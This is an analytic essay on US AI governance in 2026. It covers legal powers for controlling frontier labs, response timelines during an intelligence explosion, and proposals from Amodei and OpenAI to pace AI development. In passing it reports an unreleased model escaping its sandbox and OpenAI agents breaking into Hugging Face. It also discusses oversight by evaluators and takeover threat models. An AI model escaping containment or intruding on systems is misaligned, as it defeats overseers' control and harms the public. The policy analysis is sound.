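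The second proposal would fill the largest gap in Trump's order, because it covers models that a company never releases. Its effect would depend on how often the assessors came, which OpenAI does not specify. The framework's separate compliance audits would be annual, so they could miss most of an intelligence explosion that lasted thirteen months. Developers would have to report serious incidents involving deployed models, but this might not cover a model that escaped during an internal test.

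OpenAI's framework would also leave the final decision about a release with the developer. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. A federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. The framework would therefore give the government much better information but very little additional power over OpenAI.

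Officials could also get information from cloud providers, which know who is using their data centres. The Cairo Review suggests that these companies may become unofficial regulators. However, Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5 by testing a model it could use. A provider without such access might notice that a customer's chips were unusually busy but not know that AI had taken over the research.

### What the law allows

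No existing law clearly lets a president take over an AI company. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) looks for powers that could support a national system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. It concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation, but that existing laws could achieve some of its aims.

The Defense Production Act is among the most promising legal tools. It lets the president require a company to fulfil defence orders before its other work, which Lawfare explains could put the government first in line for Anthropic's services. During an intelligence explosion, a large enough order might divert chips from research. Making a company remove safeguards is legally harder, because it means demanding a different product. The government must also pay for what it orders, and the law does not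 typically allow it to seize a company, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). The act also contains a broader power to allocate resources, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as largely untested since the Korean War.

The same act can help officials see what companies are doing. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. A president could probably try this again sooner than Congress could pass OpenAI's framework.

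Export controls work even faster. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the letter to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The ban's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce can treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but under its own guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreign companies might use the answers to train their own models. The letter also relied on a rule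 about military-intelligence users in particular countries, although the ban applied to foreigners from every country. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

Commerce would have a stronger case if it restricted only access to the weights, since they are the technology itself. That order would keep many foreign researchers from using the model, which could slow a project that still depended on them. But American staff could keep using the model to build its successor. The government's fastest tool in 2026 was therefore effective at interrupting sales but would be much less effective against research inside the company.

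Emergency powers have a similar limit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but there might be no relevant foreign interest when an American company improves its own software on its own chips. The act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and the June lawsuit argued that Fable and its answers are covered.

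If the government took a company's property, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay. Even disclosure rules can lead to claims that the government has taken property. xAI argued that a California law on training data took its trade secrets without compensation, according to Lawfare. In March, a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown a real threat to its secrets, and the company appealed. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a value of about $1.4 trillion, and only Congress could provide enough money to compensate the owners of a company worth that much.

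In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown*, the leading case on seizure, the Supreme Court ruled the action unlawful because Congress had not authorised it. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts this with the stakes the Trump administration took in companies such as Intel with their agreement. The ruling would not prevent Congress from authorising a takeover. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that already refers to "potential nationalization" of artificial superintelligence.

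Courts also take time to rule. In *Youngstown*, Truman gave his order on 8 April and the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, eight weeks later. If an intelligence explosion lasted only months, a president might keep control of a laboratory through the most important part of it and lose the case afterwards. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours, despite the doubts about its legality, but a company that ignored an order could gain just as much from the delay, unless officials were prepared to use force.

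### Control or voluntary terms

One interpretation of events in 2026 is that the American government is gradually taking control of AI. The Cairo Review considers soft nationalisation already under way and expects it to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Several AI executives reportedly believe that they must now show officials their models early, whatever the order says. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6, Anthropic's promises about future models and Lutnick's threat to restore the licence all fit this interpretation.

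The opposite reading is that the government keeps backing away from control. It dropped the Defense Production Act, cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and chose a voluntary framework followed by a moral pledge. It also lifted the Fable restrictions in less than three weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that the administration's policy now went no further than voluntary measures. But they also warned that a government without a settled process would overreach in a crisis, and the letter to Anthropic arrived 17 days later.

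Both readings fit the record because they concern different decisions. The US government became much more willing to decide who could use a finished model, but it left companies to train new models and use them in research. That use in research matters most for a one-sided intelligence explosion. The events of 2026 are therefore fairly strong evidence that the government would interfere with a dangerous release, but little evidence that it would take charge of a project before release.

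Trump's reason for cancelling the May ceremony adds to the doubt. If officials believe that intervention could cost America its lead, rapid progress may make them more reluctant to act. Fear could overcome that reluctance, but the year's strongest actions followed a refusal to obey the Pentagon and a reported security flaw. In both cases, officials had a specific grievance against a company. They might not have one if AI progress accelerated smoothly and in secret.

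### Running it, supervising it or turning it off

Turning off a model takes the least expertise. The Commerce Department did it with a letter, although it relied on Amazon to identify the flaw and on Anthropic to repair it. Supervising research is much harder, because officials would need to understand the work well enough to know which experiments to stop.

The government had little spare capacity to review AI models. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an analyst's observation that developers had released six models in three months, and they question whether CAISI could have reviewed every model in its queue. OpenAI says CAISI needs, among other things, permanent legal status, faster hiring, better pay and access to classified computers. Rasser wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (July 2026) that the country still had no trusted, standard way to evaluate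 advanced models.

If AI were doing most of the research, inspectors would probably need AI to understand it. OpenAI suggests using AI in its proposed assessments. But the only systems able to understand the leader's work might be the leader's own, and officials would then have to trust the project they were inspecting.

Running a seized laboratory would be even harder while it depended on its staff. A proposal in Schneier on Security would have the government nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail, then run their research arms somewhat like national laboratories and their data centres like public utilities. Researchers' pay would be brought into line with the civil service, and those who objected could leave. Those terms might be acceptable after a market collapse, but during a race the government could lose the people it most needed, unless automation had already made them replaceable,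 as jhallard expects.

### How the timing compares

The table uses the previous section's worked example, in which the leader's software doubles ten times in 13.4 months, as a rough standard for the speed of the government's responses. The last column shows how many times better the leader's software would become during each response if that response ended at the tenth doubling.

| What took place in 2026 | Days | Improvement in the leader's software |
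|---|---|---|
| From Hegseth's ultimatum to the ban on Anthropic | 3 | 1.2 times |
| From the Fable 5 letter to the end of the controls | 18 | 2.6 times |
| From the announcement of Mythos to the executive order | 56 | 11 times |
| From the announcement of Mythos to the deadline for designing the voluntary framework | 116 | 43 times |
| From Anthropic's lawsuits to the September appeal ruling | 200 | 156 times |

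An angry president or cabinet secretary can act quickly enough even during this explosion. Agencies and courts can't, so any rules or inspectors the government wanted to rely on would have to be in place beforehand. All these periods also start when officials learned that something had happened. A delay of three months, about as long as Australia took to learn of the Medicare breach, would let the leader's software become 26 times better before anyone in government began to respond.

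A slower explosion, lasting several years, would give Congress time to pass a law, CAISI time to hire experts, and the courts time to rule on what the government had done.

### How far 2026 can be generalised

None of these events involved one project far ahead of the rest. Anthropic was at most a few months ahead, and it argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The government could ban Anthropic because it could still buy from other companies. If one company had a model that nobody could match, a ban would deprive the military of its best tool, and forcing the company to cooperate would look more attractive.

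The stakes were also much lower, because officials were worried about surveillance rules, hacking tools and foreign spies, not a company that might soon overpower the state. A president who believed that danger was real might accept legal risks that Trump had no reason to take in June. But by then the company might also have become better at delaying, persuading or deceiving the government.

The evidence on whether governments would be willing to act is the hardest to extend to an intelligence explosion, because it comes from one administration, whose policy changed after a phone call. A different president might act sooner or not at all. The evidence on whether governments would notice applies more directly. Officials learned about Mythos from a company that wanted to tell them. Unless the law changes, they would depend on the same goodwill to learn of an intelligence explosion, from a company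 with far more to hide.

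## Whether the leader would slow down or share control

If the government can learn of an intelligence explosion only from the company having it, much depends on what that company wants. It could use part of its lead to work on safety, invite outsiders to oversee its research, release its models, merge with another project or continue alone. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress, and their companies took some steps to their own disadvantage. But both companies still needed staff, customers and investors, while a leader deep into an intelligence explosion might need none of them.

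### How each choice would change the outcome

| The leader's choice | Effect on the number of powers | Effect on government control |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down alone | Followers get closer, so several powers are more likely | Officials may relax, or take over to speed the project up if they fear China will win |
| Invites oversight | Little direct effect | Officials see more and can step in sooner |
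| Releases its model weights | Several powers are more likely, if others have enough chips to use them | Control is harder, because many people hold the AI |
| Merges with another project | Fewer powers | Control is easier, because there is one organisation to deal with |
| Presses on in secret | One power is more likely | Officials may act late, and then more forcefully |

The effect of slowing down also depends on who slows down and how. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, the leader is three months ahead, and after ten doublings its software is 26 times as good as the follower's. If the leader had first stopped all research for six weeks while the follower carried on, its lead would have shrunk to about seven weeks, and its software would have been only 9 times as good.

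A speed limit on both projects would leave the leader's head start unchanged but keep the capability gap small. If the leader were three months ahead and neither project could double the quality of its software more than once every three months, the leader's software would stay twice as good. A company can therefore sincerely support a speed limit for everyone and still expect to finish first. A cap on capability would let the follower catch up three months after the leader reached the cap.

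### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which made him worry that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

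Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast AI progresses. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. In his November essay, he describes this third step as seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls.

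Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without such penalties, evaluators would give outsiders information about the leader but no control over it.

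The November essay partly answers this objection. It proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. The government could block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release. That would amount to soft nationalisation, since a company would keep its shareholders but lose the final say over its most important decisions. Unlike the June executive order, the law would also cover models that a company never released.

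Under the limit on self-improvement, a company that developed a significantly better model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He doesn't object to lesser forms, such as AI that writes code for filtering data.

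A waiting period has the largest effect when progress is fastest. In the earlier example, the tenth doubling takes only 12 days, so even a 14-day wait would force the leader to do that work with an older model. But the rule needs a clear definition of a new model. If a company kept improving a model in small steps, it could argue that no single step was significant enough to trigger the waiting period.

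### What Anthropic did, and how much time it gained

Besides the proposed law, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes three measures Anthropic took on its own. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

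The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used a quantitative model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, with a wide range of possible outcomes, though he thinks this median is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop research. Its staff and AI systems can keep finding better methods, which the postponed run can use.

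The waiting periods do better in the same model. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Those longer delays are generous estimates because they assume the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

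Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. That may be right commercially, since a rival could release a better product during those weeks, but the delay matters much less for who ends up in control. If the leader in the earlier example lost three days of progress, then after ten doublings its software would still be about 25 times as good as the follower's, instead of 26. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which the estimate for the training delay doesn't cover.

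Pausing general release could widen the leader's advantage, because followers can't distil the new model but Anthropic can still use it for research after 14 days. A cautious company and one that wanted to pull ahead in secret would both hold back their best models, so outsiders can't tell the two apart without knowing how the company uses those models internally.

### The argument for an international agreement

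Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so it couldn't slow down enough alone without losing its lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even that delay would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held China back.

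The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland gives two examples of a suitable deal: "Plan A", from the project's *AI 2040* website, and "Plan S", MIRI's proposed agreement. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, the United States would follow "Plan B", resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while looking for ways to slow China down.

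An agreement would leave at least two states able to check each other's power, while Plan B aims to keep America ahead. Under Plan B, the US government would need a lot of control over American companies to hold them at exactly the right speed. Both plans depend on the government, since no company can negotiate with Beijing or enforce a national pause.

Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. He therefore differs from Lifland mostly in that he would wait for a deal before pausing, whereas Lifland would pause to help get one.

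Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, doubts that the lead is worth what it would take to protect it. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming advantage. The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies is not enough for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It wants the United Nations to work on verification. It also wants a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition to have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

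### OpenAI's version of pacing

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. In September, Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. He publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay the day it appeared and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms.

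On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

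Such limits, if the companies did enforce them, would do more than a speed limit to keep the world multipolar, because the leader would have to stop at each threshold while others caught up. Keeping rivals close fits the view in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But the leader would also be the first to meet the safety conditions, and could pass the next threshold before its rivals reached the previous one.

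### Rivals, shareholders and the White House

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would achieve little, because it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI also wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

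Investors add to this pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. While preparing for the sale, it spoke of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) cites that figure as a reason not to rely on the industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Shareholders who bought shares expecting rapid growth may object if the company gives up its lead, though so far they have seen only a six-week delay.

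President Trump at first rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the idea a "sick conspiracy" two days after Amodei's first essay, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which asks companies for outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A president with these views might see a leading company that slowed down as a problem, and could nationalise the project to speed it up.

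### Antitrust law

Rival companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict output together. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like that. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that Europe has no one companies could ask for a similar waiver.

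On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Public statements are weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a signed contract, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption for slowing down could also help the largest companies agree on other things, such as prices or how to keep new competitors out.

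Companies can avoid most of this antitrust problem by acting alone or by asking for a law that binds them all. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, and a company that obeys a limit Congress sets on the pace of AI development is not conspiring with its rivals. Antitrust law therefore encourages companies to seek limits from the government rather than agree on them among themselves. It also makes mergers between leading companies harder, which helps keep several of them in existence.

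### Proving restraint

A leader that slows down gains little trust unless others can see that it has slowed down. Customers can't tell which model Anthropic's researchers are using, so they can't check the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could check it if they saw records of which models ran on which chips. American rivals might accept the evaluators' word, especially if the same evaluators worked in every company.

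China's government would have less reason to, because it would have to trust American evaluators inside an American company, working under rules that the company or Washington had written. The United States would also be keeping its export controls in place, which looks more like an effort to stay ahead than a shared slowdown. The evaluators' work could still help a treaty by serving as a model for international inspections, since it would show what inspectors need to see and how much commercial secrecy a company has to give up.

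### The best case that promises would bind the leader

A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its promises more easily. Competition is the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI give for not slowing down more, and a long lead would remove that reason. Investors would also lose influence, because a company that no longer needed their money could ignore their demands for faster growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can already legally weigh a public mission against profit.

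The companies have also made some sacrifices while competition was fierce. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the company's safety standards woefully inadequate. He agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

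Automation might even strengthen a company's formal rules. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A chief executive whose researchers were AI systems could not rely on such a threat. If the company had trained those systems to obey its board and to refuse orders that broke its published commitments, the board might find it easier to enforce a decision than OpenAI's board did.

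### The best case that they would not

The pressures that now encourage companies to behave responsibly would also weaken. Amodei's "race to the top" strategy relies on making responsible practices a competitive advantage. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. A leader whose AI did the research would not need to attract researchers, and one that could finance itself would care much less about customers.

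Many of the promises also leave the company to judge whether it has kept them. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI before it did, but OpenAI would have decided which projects qualified. In April 2026 the company published new principles, which replaced the charter, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*. OpenAI now promises to resist the concentration of power and to leave key decisions to democratic processes, but it could replace these principles just as easily.

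Corporate structures are harder to change than published principles, but companies can change them too. Altman said in 2020 that success might let OpenAI capture all the future value in the reachable universe, and that one group of investors should not have it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this remark to argue that OpenAI's restructuring endangered the nonprofit's right to control the business. Delaware law also lets only shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for neglecting the public mission, so the people a dominant AI company might harm would have no standing.

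Finally, a board's authority depends on people or machines that carry out its decisions. If a chief executive or a few engineers could change what the AI obeyed, they could ignore the board, as in the insider takeovers described earlier. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei acknowledges a version of this danger, naming AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. A leader that wanted to break its promises could also always give the respectable reason that China was about to catch up.

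The case against relying on voluntary promises is stronger, because the best case for them requires the leader's goodwill to last after the incentives that now reward it are gone. AI trained to uphold the company's rules is an exception, but developers would have to train it that way, and let outsiders verify it, before anyone had a reason to remove the safeguard. Amodei's proposed government power to halt internal training would also have to be established early, while the company still depends on others and can lose a dispute over such a law. Once the company no longer depends on them, officials might have to enforce the law against an organisation more capable than they are.
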